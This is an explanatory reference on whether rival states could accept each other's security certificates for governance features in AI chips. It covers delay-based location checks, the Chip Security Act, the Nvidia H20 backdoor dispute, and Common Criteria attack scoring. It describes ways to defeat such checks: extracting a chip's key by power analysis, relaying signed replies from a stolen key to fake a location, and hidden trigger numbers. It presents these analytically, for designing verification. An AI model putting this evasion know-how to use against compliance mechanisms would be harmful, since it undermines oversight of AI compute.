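# Mutual Recognition of Hardware Security Certification Between Rival States

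## What does a hardware security certificate certify?

A hardware security certificate is a formal statement by a responsible body that a laboratory properly examined a named product against written requirements. Governments, banks and large companies rely on these certificates because they cannot take apart every smart card, router or processor they buy. The best-known schemes are Common Criteria, an international standard for examining the security of computer products, and FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian standard for the parts of a product that perform cryptography. China runs its own schemes. The Open Compute Project, an industry body whose members share data-centre hardware designs, runs a programme called S.A.F.E. for reviewing firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip.

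Buyers who rely on hardware security certificates usually have some reason to trust the body behind them, but rival states do not. Suppose two rival states agreed to limit how they use advanced AI chips and relied partly on functions inside the chips to check compliance, such as one that reports a chip's location or one that stops it from running without a licence. Each state would want assurance that the function works and that no other function is hidden alongside it. However, the other state might have made the chips or might house them. A certificate is the usual way to assure people who cannot examine a product themselves. How far it could help here depends first on what it covers.

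### From vendor to certificate

A company that makes an AI accelerator, a processor for training and running AI models, might want a certificate for the part of the chip that protects its cryptographic keys. The company, as the vendor, describes the product down to the exact version, the security properties it claims and the conditions under which they hold. It then hires a laboratory to do the *evaluation*, which involves reading the design documents, running tests and, in more thorough evaluations, trying to break the product's security. Common Criteria adds standard lists of requirements for types of product, called Protection Profiles, and a scale for how thorough the evaluation was.

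The laboratory sends its report to a certification body, often a government agency. Staff there check that the laboratory applied the requirements correctly and return the report for more work if it did not. Once they are satisfied, the body issues the certificate. This step is called *certification*, or validation in the FIPS 140-3 programme.

*Accreditation* applies to the laboratory, not the chip. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory's staff, equipment and procedures and confirms that it can competently perform a given kind of test, though an accredited laboratory can still miss a flaw. In the United States, for example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology accredits the laboratories that test cryptographic products.

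*Mutual recognition* is an arrangement under which states give each other's certificates the same weight as their own. A vendor with a certificate from Japan can then sell to a Canadian agency, within set limits, without paying for a second evaluation. Here Japan, whose body issued the certificate, is the certifying state, and Canada is the relying state.

The relying state sees very little of this process directly. It reads a certificate and a short public report, and trusts that the certification body checked the laboratory's work, that the accreditation body checked the laboratory, and that no government pressured any of them. The vendor normally chooses and pays the laboratory. Allies treat these as administrative matters, but between rivals, the relying state may suspect the certifying state itself of planting a backdoor.

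### What the certificate leaves out

Even an honest certificate covers only a named version of a product. If the laboratory evaluated version 2.1 of the accelerator's firmware and the vendor ships version 2.2 a month later to fix a bug, the certificate does not cover the new version until the certification body accepts the change. Version 2.2 may well be safer, but no laboratory has examined it. In the meantime, the owner must either keep running firmware with a known bug or install an uncertified fix.

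The certificate also covers only stated claims. If the vendor claims that nobody can read the chip's private key from outside, the laboratory tests that claim, but it has no duty to check whether the chip reports its location accurately or to search the silicon for functions that the product's documents do not declare. An evaluator may find an undeclared function by chance, but searching for one is a different and much larger job.

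A certificate also depends on assumptions about how the hardware will be used. Vendors of data-centre equipment commonly assume a locked room and an honest administrator, which is reasonable for a bank guarding its own servers. Those assumptions fail in an agreement between rivals, because the host state, on whose territory or under whose control the chips run, may be the attacker. It has the key to the room, the staff, good microscopes and as much time as it wants. A certificate that assumes a friendly owner may therefore be accurate but almost useless to the relying state.

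Finally, laboratories examine samples and design files, not every chip produced. Most buyers trust the factory to make chips that match the sample.

### Governance features and the root of trust

A governance feature is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports or limits how or where the chip is used, so that someone can check or enforce a rule. *Location verification* gives evidence of where a chip is. *Usage reporting* gives evidence of what it has been doing, such as how many hours it ran, how many other chips it worked with, or whether its workload looked like training a large model. *Licensing*, or a usage limit, restricts what the chip can do, for instance by slowing it when a signed permit expires.

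American legislators have considered all three. The original May 2025 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* required location verification and told the Secretary of Commerce to study both "workload verification methods" and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips.

All these features depend on the chip's root of trust, the small part that holds its identity keys and checks the firmware before it runs. An accelerator has a private key, which should never leave the chip, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. The root of trust digitally signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm which chip signed a message and that nobody altered it on the way. An attacker who copies the private key can forge reports that look the same as true ones, and an attacker who gets false firmware past the check can make the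 real chip sign false reports. An evaluation of a governance feature is therefore of little use unless it also covers the root of trust.

### A timed challenge, worked through

Location verification is the best running example because the physics is simple and working versions exist. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, argues that satellite positioning suits phones but AI chips need a check based on signal delay. An accelerator in a server rack has no antenna with a view of the sky. Even if it had one, its owner could feed it false satellite signals.

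1. At the factory, the vendor creates a pair of keys for each accelerator. The private key stays in the root of trust, and the vendor enters the public key in a register next to the chip's serial number.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The root of trust signs the number and returns the signature.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the register. Since nobody could know the random number beforehand, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.

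Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if a signal takes *t* milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, the chip is at most 100*t* km from the server. A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or in Jakarta, about 900 km away, but not on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away.

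A suspicious state would want to use more pessimistic numbers, because a host with a microwave link or hollow-core fibre can move signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. The third column below allows for that speed.

| Round trip | Maximum distance in ordinary fibre | Maximum distance at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

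Signing also takes time. If the server's operator knows that the chip needs 2 ms to sign, subtracting that time shrinks the radius of the 10 ms circle from 1,000 km to 800 km. But the smaller radius depends on the vendor's claim that the chip cannot sign any faster, so a cautious relying state would not subtract the 2 ms.

A prompt reply is evidence that the signer is near, because a host can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow reply doesn't show where the signer is, since the chip may have moved or the network may be congested. The circle is also coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an estimate of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. By the same arithmetic, that precision requires a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, and hence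 a server in the same city. This may be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but it would often not be enough to distinguish between neighbouring data centres.

Strictly, the timing locates only the private key. If the host state extracts the key, a matchbox-sized device beside the Singapore server can respond in place of an accelerator on another continent. A rival can verify the speed of light and insist on running the server itself, but it would need a certificate to show that the key never left the chip, because it cannot so easily verify that.

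Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already operates something similar. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. It uses signal delay as well as data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that an open-source program on each server sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and that a cryptographic check confirms that the components are authentic on the two newest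 chip generations. Anyone can read the open-source program, but outsiders mostly have to trust Nvidia about the keys and the cloud service.

### The Chip Security Act

Legislation makes all this pressing. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced matching bills to stop the smuggling of export-controlled AI chips (Mulligan, 2025, *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The original House text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip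 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports both statements. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), an opinion article, mentions demonstrations of delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100.

The bill became less strict as it moved through Congress. By mid-July 2025, a redlined draft of the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) had doubled the deadline to one year, listed audits and company statements as alternatives to location signals, and removed the studies of workload verification and of changing a chip's functionality. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published the same day, describes a voice vote. The sponsors then turned to the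 annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate's version included the measure by November. That month, a scandal over Nvidia's ties to a Singapore customer accused of supplying restricted chips to China strengthened the push, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The journalist Eastland reported from unnamed sources that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last legislator whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to put the Act in the final package with minimal changes.

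As of 4 December 2026, it was not law. Negotiators had not published the final text, and Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

The fullest recent guide to its contents is the version that the sponsor filed in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre AI chips, one that allows reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted them to a country of concern. The definition leaves a wide choice:

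- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them or from another body the Secretary deems reliable;
- location checks by timed signals to a "trusted landmark server", using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that gives the Secretary "significant confidence".

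The Secretary may vary the requirement by region and by company, so the Act could take effect without any chip answering a timed challenge. The attestations on the list are company statements, not cryptographic signatures. The 2025 draft called them "certifications", though no laboratory examines anything. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, which gives those under inspection time to remove incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Rehman also notes that the Act permits but does not require Commerce to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, which could later help verify a treaty.

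The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The June text is weaker. It states only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so vendors remain free to build them. Opponents worry about accidental security flaws as much as deliberate ones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location functions would introduce new weaknesses into the chips. The concern is greater in Beijing, where regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

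The June text gives a foreign government little to ease that fear. It exempts chips inside the United States, so the host state is always foreign. It does not require an independent laboratory to evaluate the mechanisms. The closest it comes is an assessment by the Secretary, due after two years, of how easily and at what cost an owner could tamper with them. Commerce may put the sensitive parts of that assessment in a classified annex.

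## What would make a rival state accept a certificate?

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the company sold to China under American export rules, and to submit supporting documents. In a statement carried in English by TRT World (2025), the CAC said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. The CAC did not identify a flaw in the H20 itself.

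The Chip Security Act was part of China's case against Nvidia, although it was still only a bill. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, calls this the most interesting part of the episode. The White House had recommended exploring location verification a week before the summons. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices through hidden signals.

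Nvidia denied the allegations the same day. Its later post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a secret way into its chips would be a gift to hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The post explains why a backdoor would be a bad idea but offers nothing that a Chinese engineer could check.

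A commentary from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. The China Media Project later pointed out that the commentary was a social media post by one of the paper's editors and never appeared in print, so it carried less authority than most reports assumed.

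The commercial damage came quickly. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, relayed a report that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases altogether. Nvidia then told some suppliers to stop producing the chip, according to Tech Newsday's *Nvidia halts production of H20 AI chip after China security warning* (2025).

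A signed denial that a chip has a backdoor is weak evidence, because a company that had built one would sign the denial too. A certificate from an American laboratory would have covered only the functions that Nvidia declared. Chinese engineers could have learned much more from the full design files and firmware source code, but sharing these would have exposed Nvidia's most valuable secrets, and the files would not have shown that the chips in Chinese servers matched them.

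Nvidia also had a harder task than the CAC. The CAC could have proved its case by demonstrating one remote shutdown, but no single document can prove that a chip has no backdoor. At most, Nvidia could have offered a process in which Chinese engineers picked chips at random from a shipment, compared them with the design and reviewed every firmware update.

### Two fears

The CAC's complaint reflects a host state's fear that a hidden function will spy on it or disable its chips in a crisis. The state that wants the rule followed on those chips fears that the host will defeat the governance feature, for example by stealing the private key or loading false firmware. In the H20 case China was the host, but under a two-way agreement each state would have both fears. Hidden functions could also worry the state that wants the rule followed, because a chip designed in the host state might have an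 undeclared mode for training a model without reporting the work.

Both fears arise even in the timed location check, where a server sends the chip a random number and the chip signs it. The host cannot tell a random number from a coded command, and a designer could build a chip that shuts down permanently when it receives one particular number. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so testing them all at a billion per second would take around 10²² years.

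The host can protect itself without finding the trigger:

1. It places its own device between the network and the chip.
2. The device combines the server's number with a secret value and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that scrambles its input irreversibly. The chip signs the result.
3. The host sends the secret value back with the signature, so that the server can repeat the calculation and check the signature.

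The server's operator no longer controls which number reaches the chip, and the host still cannot prepare a reply in advance. This blocks only one way of sending the chip a trigger, which could also arrive in a firmware update or in the data that the chip processes.

Few conflicts between the two fears can be resolved so neatly. More often, evidence that reassures one state exposes something the other state or the vendor wants to keep secret.

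| Evidence | Whom it reassures | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Design files and firmware source code | The host, which can search them for hidden functions | The vendor's trade secrets and the way the chip detects tampering |
| Reports of attacks on sample chips | The other side, which learns how hard it is to steal a key | A guide to stealing the key, if the host reads it |
| Inspectors in the data centre | The other side, which can count chips and check seals | The host's models, data and customers |
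| Scans of finished chips, compared with the design | Both | The chip's layout, to competing designers |

How much the design files would help an attacker depends on how the chip is protected. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern digital signatures meet that standard, so a vendor can safely publish the method. Physical protections meet it less well, because a thief who knows where the tamper sensors are can try to drill around them. A vendor whose chip relies on keeping such details secret has both security and commercial reasons to withhold the documents that the host wants.

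### The six acceptance tests

Six conditions follow from these fears. A certification scheme that fails any of them gives a rival a specific reason to refuse its certificates.

1. *Both states agree the requirements.* A laboratory compares a product with a written list, so whoever writes the list decides what counts as secure. The Clipper Chip fails this test. Its designers intended the government to have access, so a chip with a working backdoor would have met the requirements, and an honest laboratory would have had to pass it. A list that the host wrote alone could fail in the opposite way, by leaving out every attack that needs physical access to the chip.

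2. *The relying state trusts the evaluators or has its own among them.* Evaluators have to judge how long to keep attacking a product and which odd results to pursue, and a government can put pressure on a laboratory in its territory. China's review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, fails this test. The CAC opened the review on 31 March 2023 and announced seven weeks later that Micron had failed. As Geopolitechs recounts, the dispute then went to politicians, with the US Senate majority leader and the commerce secretary negotiating directly with the Chinese government.

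3. *The relying state can see enough evidence to repeat the finding.* Even evaluators whom both sides chose can make mistakes, and an intelligence service can bribe them. To repeat a finding, a state's own engineers need samples of the same chip, the test programs, the raw results and access to similar equipment. Both parties to the H20 dispute failed this test. The CAC cited American experts without naming them, and Nvidia gave its word.

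4. *The evaluation looks for hidden functions.* An accelerator could pass every test of its location check and still contain the 128-bit trigger described above. To have a chance of finding the trigger, evaluators must study the design and ask what each part is for. They must also account for parts that look suspicious for innocent reasons. A Chinese columnist quoted by Today Headline, a news site, argued that Nvidia's chips contain private, encrypted data areas in which a backdoor is technically possible. A root of trust needs a private area for its keys, so an evaluation that skipped that area would leave the suspicion standing.

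5. *Someone can show that the delivered chip is the one evaluated.* Labels do not show this. Smugglers whom US investigators caught in Texas allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A host has a deeper worry, which another commentator quoted by Today Headline raised by citing the chairman of Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company. He claimed that someone could implant malicious code while a factory makes, packages or tests a chip, which is after the designers have finished. A valid signature from the chip would not rule this out, because a factory could put a genuine key into an altered chip.

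6. *Evaluators examine updates too.* A vendor can add a function to a chip years after the sale, and a host that refuses all updates keeps bugs that it could exploit itself. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows how quickly things change. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as monitoring software for customers to install, and did not automatically receive every user's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Less than a year later Nvidia made it compulsory for some overseas cloud providers and added physical inspections, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reported. Evaluators who had cleared an Nvidia chip in August 2025 would have seen none of this.

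The Fleet Intelligence case also shows a limit of the sixth test. In its denial, Nvidia had distinguished backdoors from optional software that the user controls. The software is no longer optional for the affected cloud providers, but Nvidia made that change through its terms of business, without new code, so examining updates would not have caught it. Two states would have to specify in their agreement what each may do with a declared function.

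### What mutually trusted hardware would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an idea of the engineering involved in verifying AI agreements. It examines how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance, assuming that well-resourced states will try to cheat. In one method, a data centre declares what its chips have been doing, and the verifier re-runs a sample of the work to see whether the results match.

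Neither state would send its code and models to a computer its rival controls, so the re-running would have to happen in a mutually trusted data centre. Scher and Thiergart define this as one that all parties trust to be secure enough not to leak sensitive information about the work, and they call such infrastructure "a tall order".

Location checks mainly require that the chip leave the factory with the correct mechanism inside and resist tampering well enough to protect its private key. Confidential Computing, a feature of some Nvidia chips, isolates a program even from the owner of the machine. Two states could use it to run only code that both had approved, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state.

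Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet gone through peer review, go further into the hardware. Their list of unsolved problems includes:

- a way to check whether a scan of a finished chip matches the code in which its engineers specified the circuits;
- open and thoroughly vetted designs for checking firmware at start-up, isolating programs and resisting tampering, which leading chip makers would then have to adopt;
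- small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure together;
- devices outside the chip, such as taps on the traffic between chips, that both sides have vetted.

Progress on the first problem would help with the fifth acceptance test by tying the delivered chip to the evaluated design. Open designs would help with the third and fourth tests, since engineers from both states could read them without anyone's permission. They would also follow Kerckhoffs's principle, although it is not yet known whether physical protections would still work once their designs were published. A vendor would lose little by publishing only the security parts of a chip, but the secret parts could then contain hidden functions. The two sides would still need a way to examine how the parts connect.

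Baker and colleagues also urge caution about features that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. With licensing, for example, a certificate could truthfully state that a chip stops working when its permit expires, but the host would still refuse the certificate if the rival alone issued the permits. The fourth test would not catch this function, because it is not hidden. When agreeing on the requirements, the states would have to decide who controls the permits.

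Chip features and external devices are not ready yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent them until research makes substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart say most of the mechanisms they describe need years of work. Some cruder methods are available sooner. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, and governments could interview staff or protect whistleblowers. These methods would also let a state accept a weaker certificate, because a state with inspectors in the building does not depend on the chip alone.

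### Would any evidence be enough?

A rival that wants to reject a chip may find a reason regardless of the six tests, and the H20 episode gives this view some support. Unnamed sources cited by Notebookcheck, a technology news site, said that the CAC told companies to stop ordering the chip within a week of 15 July, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made remarks that senior Chinese officials found insulting. If so, the halt came before the CAC had asked Nvidia for any documents. The same sources said that China's economic planning agency, which wants the country to make its own chips, asked companies to stop buying any Nvidia chips.

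Later complaints went beyond security. Chinese state media also called the H20 outdated (Tom's Hardware, *China state media says Nvidia H20 GPUs are unsafe and outdated*), and in September the CAC told companies to cancel orders for a different Nvidia chip (Bloomberg, *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*, 2025).

The sceptic is right that a certificate cannot make a state want to cooperate. A scheme must pass all six tests to be accepted, but passing them does not guarantee acceptance. Still, if a state rejects certificates from a scheme that passes all six, its rival learns that the obstacle is political, and the negotiators can stop commissioning laboratory work.

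There is also evidence that states do not insist on certainty. The 2025 notices were strictest about government and security work, which suggests that officials worried less about ordinary commercial use. In 2026 Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, including the H200, to China in a single quarter before it stopped, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 and comes from the same company, under the same laws. China bought the chips without the proof that the commentary had demanded, but this does not show that Beijing weighed the risk of a backdoor and accepted it. Officials may have decided that there was no backdoor, or needed the chips too badly to care.

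A state can accept a known risk more easily if evaluators put a number on it. Suppose they report that a skilled team needs a week in a laboratory to extract the key from one chip. A host that wanted to cheat with 10,000 chips would then need 10,000 team-weeks, or nearly two years' work for 100 teams. The other side might well accept that risk, particularly if it also had inspectors. The estimate no longer holds if every chip shares a flaw that is quick to exploit, such as a firmware bug that the host can trigger by sending a file. The other side should therefore worry more about shared flaws than about slow attacks on single chips.

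The host's risk does not divide this way, because a single hidden command could disable every chip at once. But the host can limit the damage by keeping the chips out of military and government systems, as the 2025 notices urged.

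## How would Common Criteria evaluate a governance feature?

In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their separate rules for evaluating computer security into Common Criteria, so that vendors would not face a different evaluation in each market. The current edition dates from November 2022. According to the testing laboratory atsec (2024), certification bodies stopped accepting ordinary new evaluations under the previous edition at the end of June 2024, and after 2027 new evaluations cannot use Protection Profiles written for that edition. Anyone drafting a Protection Profile for a governance feature today would therefore follow the 2022 rules.

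Suppose that the vendor of an AI accelerator wants a certificate for its timed location check.

### From the boundary to the certificate

1. *Target of evaluation.* The vendor first decides what the laboratory will examine. ND iTC (2025), a community of vendors, laboratories and agencies that writes the evaluation rules for network devices, defines the target as a set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its guidance documents. The vendor could include the whole accelerator, with its tens of billions of transistors. It would pay far less to include only the root of trust and the firmware that answers the challenge.

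2. *Security Target.* The vendor writes a document listing the threats, the assumptions about the chip's surroundings and the requirements that the chip meets. The evaluators check this document before they test anything. If it names key theft as a threat and contains no requirement that counters it, the evaluation fails.

3. *Protection Profile.* If someone has already written requirements for this type of product, the vendor can claim to meet them. Otherwise the vendor chooses its own threats and assumptions, and can leave out the awkward ones.

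4. *Functional requirements* describe what the product does. The vendor picks them from a catalogue, which ISO/IEC (2026), the international standards bodies, reissued in May, and fills in the blanks. The entry on proof of origin suits the signed reply. If nothing in the catalogue fits, the vendor writes its own requirement and the evaluators check that it is clear enough to test.

5. *Assurance requirements* set out what evidence the vendor must hand over and what the evaluators must do with it. An Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL, is a ready-made package of these.

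6. *Evaluation technical report.* The laboratory records its tests, its reasoning and a verdict. The vendor may dispute parts of the report. On attack ratings, for example, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lets the vendor challenge the evaluators' figures and gives the certification body the final decision.

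7. *Certificate.* The certification body publishes the certificate with a short report. The full technical report normally stays confidential, which is a problem for a rival that wants to repeat the findings.

The tests can be mundane. For network devices, evaluators trigger each event that the device should log and compare the record with the format in the manual. If they cannot successfully complete every prescribed activity, the device fails, except in rare cases that the certification body must approve. ND iTC also forbids evaluators from carrying out activities for requirements that the vendor has not claimed.

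### What each EAL adds

ISO/IEC (2022) defines the EALs as predefined sets of assurance components. Each level includes everything in the level below and adds evidence or work. The last column gives the depth of the search for weaknesses, which Common Criteria calls AVA_VAN and grades from 1 to 5.

| Level | Official name | Main additions | AVA_VAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | A basic description of the interfaces, the user guides, some independent tests | 1 |
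| EAL2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design, the vendor's own test results, delivery procedures | 2 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, security controls at the development site | 2 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A detailed design, plus source code or circuit descriptions that evaluators check by sample | 3 |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design in a notation with fixed rules, a cleaner internal structure | 4 |
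| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security rules, and a match between the design and all of the code | 5 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical specifications of the interfaces and design; evaluators repeat all the vendor's tests | 5 |

The top of the scale suits only very simple products. The official list, Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024), includes a Dutch data diode at EAL7+. A data diode lets data through in only one direction, and the plus sign means the vendor added components beyond the standard package.

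That plus sign can hide a large difference. The same list gives EAL4+ to both Fortinet's FortiOS 7.0.7, the software for a firewall, and Waterfall's WF-500, a one-way gateway. Fortinet added a procedure for handling reported flaws but kept the search for weaknesses at AVA_VAN.3, the standard level for EAL4. Waterfall raised that search to AVA_VAN.5, so its gateway had to withstand much harder attacks. A relying state that looked only at the EAL would treat the two products as equals.

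### Rating an attack

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out how evaluators search for vulnerabilities. At AVA_VAN.1 and 2, they need to know only the kind of flaws that appear in public bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3 up, they also search conference papers and university theses. At AVA_VAN.4 and 5, they must plan the search in advance and cover all the design evidence.

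When an attack works, they rate its difficulty by adding points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the attack and carry it out | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted, such as documents under a confidentiality agreement: 3; sensitive, confined to certain teams at the vendor: 7; critical, confined to a few individuals: 11 |
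| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0; easy (under a day and under 10 samples): 1; moderate (under a month and under 100 samples): 4; difficult (a month or more, or at least 100 samples): 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several kinds of bespoke: 9 |

The total decides which levels the product can still reach:

| Total | Attacker needed | Highest level the product can pass |
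|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose a team tries to extract the accelerator's private key. The team takes the chip out of its rack, sends it numbers the team has chosen, and measures tiny variations in the chip's power draw while it signs. After five weeks of measurements, the team has enough data to calculate the key. The attack takes two months, including preparation. It requires experts in both electronics and cryptography, a technical manual that the vendor shares under a confidentiality agreement, and power-analysis tools, which the methodology classes as specialised.

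The score depends on who owns the chip:

| Factor | Host state, attacking its own chip | Intruder in an honest owner's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **22** | **32** |

Whether the chip passes AVA_VAN.5 depends on which attacker the Security Target describes. The chip fails if the attacker is the host, because the host can work on its own chip for as long as it likes. It passes comfortably if the attacker is an intruder. The evaluators might even dismiss the intruder's attack, because the methodology lets them rule out an attack if patrols would catch the attacker first.

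Even when evaluators treat the host as the attacker, they can pass a chip that a state could break. Suppose the vendor improves the chip so that the attack takes four months and a purpose-built machine. The score against the host rises to 13 + 8 + 3 + 0 + 7 = 31, so the chip passes AVA_VAN.5 and the evaluators record the attack as a *residual vulnerability*, a known weakness that the assumed attacker cannot exploit. However, a state could easily spare a small team for four months. The top band begins at 25 points, and an attack with that score is well within the means of an intelligence service. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators need not test beyond the attacker they have assumed.

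Two states could set their own, higher threshold. The Common Criteria methodology allows for something like this, because it describes its point values as mathematically unproven and accepts that some technologies may need different ones. But the scale limits how high the threshold could go. An attack by a host that owns the chips and has stolen the design earns no points for opportunity or knowledge, so the hardest possible attack earns 36 points: 19 for time, 8 for expertise and 9 for equipment. An attack that takes seven months earns the same points for time as one that takes seven years. For a treaty lasting a decade, the evaluators would have to report estimated months and costs as well as points.

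They would also have to separate the first theft from later ones. The general table gives one score for finding an attack and carrying it out, whereas the guidance for smart cards scores the two phases separately, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips. ENISA does the same for hardware in tamper-resistant boxes and assumes that a different attacker carries out the later thefts from a written script. In its table, spending more than a month finding an attack earns 5 points for time, and spending up to a day repeating it earns 2. A host with 10,000 chips cares mostly about the score for repeating it. Both methods add the phases together for the final rating, so the relying state would need to see the score for each phase.

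It would also need to know which scoring table the laboratory used. A product resists High attackers if every successful attack scores at least 25 on the general table, but at least 31 on the smart-card table.

### The nearest existing profiles

The profile closest in purpose is DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025). A dedicated security component holds keys and performs cryptography for the rest of a device, which is close to what this reference calls a root of trust. Google, Samsung, two testing laboratories, and the American and British government schemes contributed to the profile. A *collaborative* profile, or cPP, comes from an international technical community rather than from one vendor or government.

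Its functional requirements match the accelerator well, covering protected storage, the root of trust, physical attack, deliberately induced faults, debug modes and firmware. An additional requirement covers a service for proving that data are authentic, which is close to what the signed reply does. Vendors can evaluate a component once and reuse the evidence for every device that contains an identical one.

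The assurance requirements are much lighter. The vendor supplies a basic description of the interfaces, and the evaluators do the lowest level of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1. The product would fail this component only if an attack worth fewer than 10 points succeeded, so the hypothetical 22-point attack on the accelerator's key would not prevent certification.

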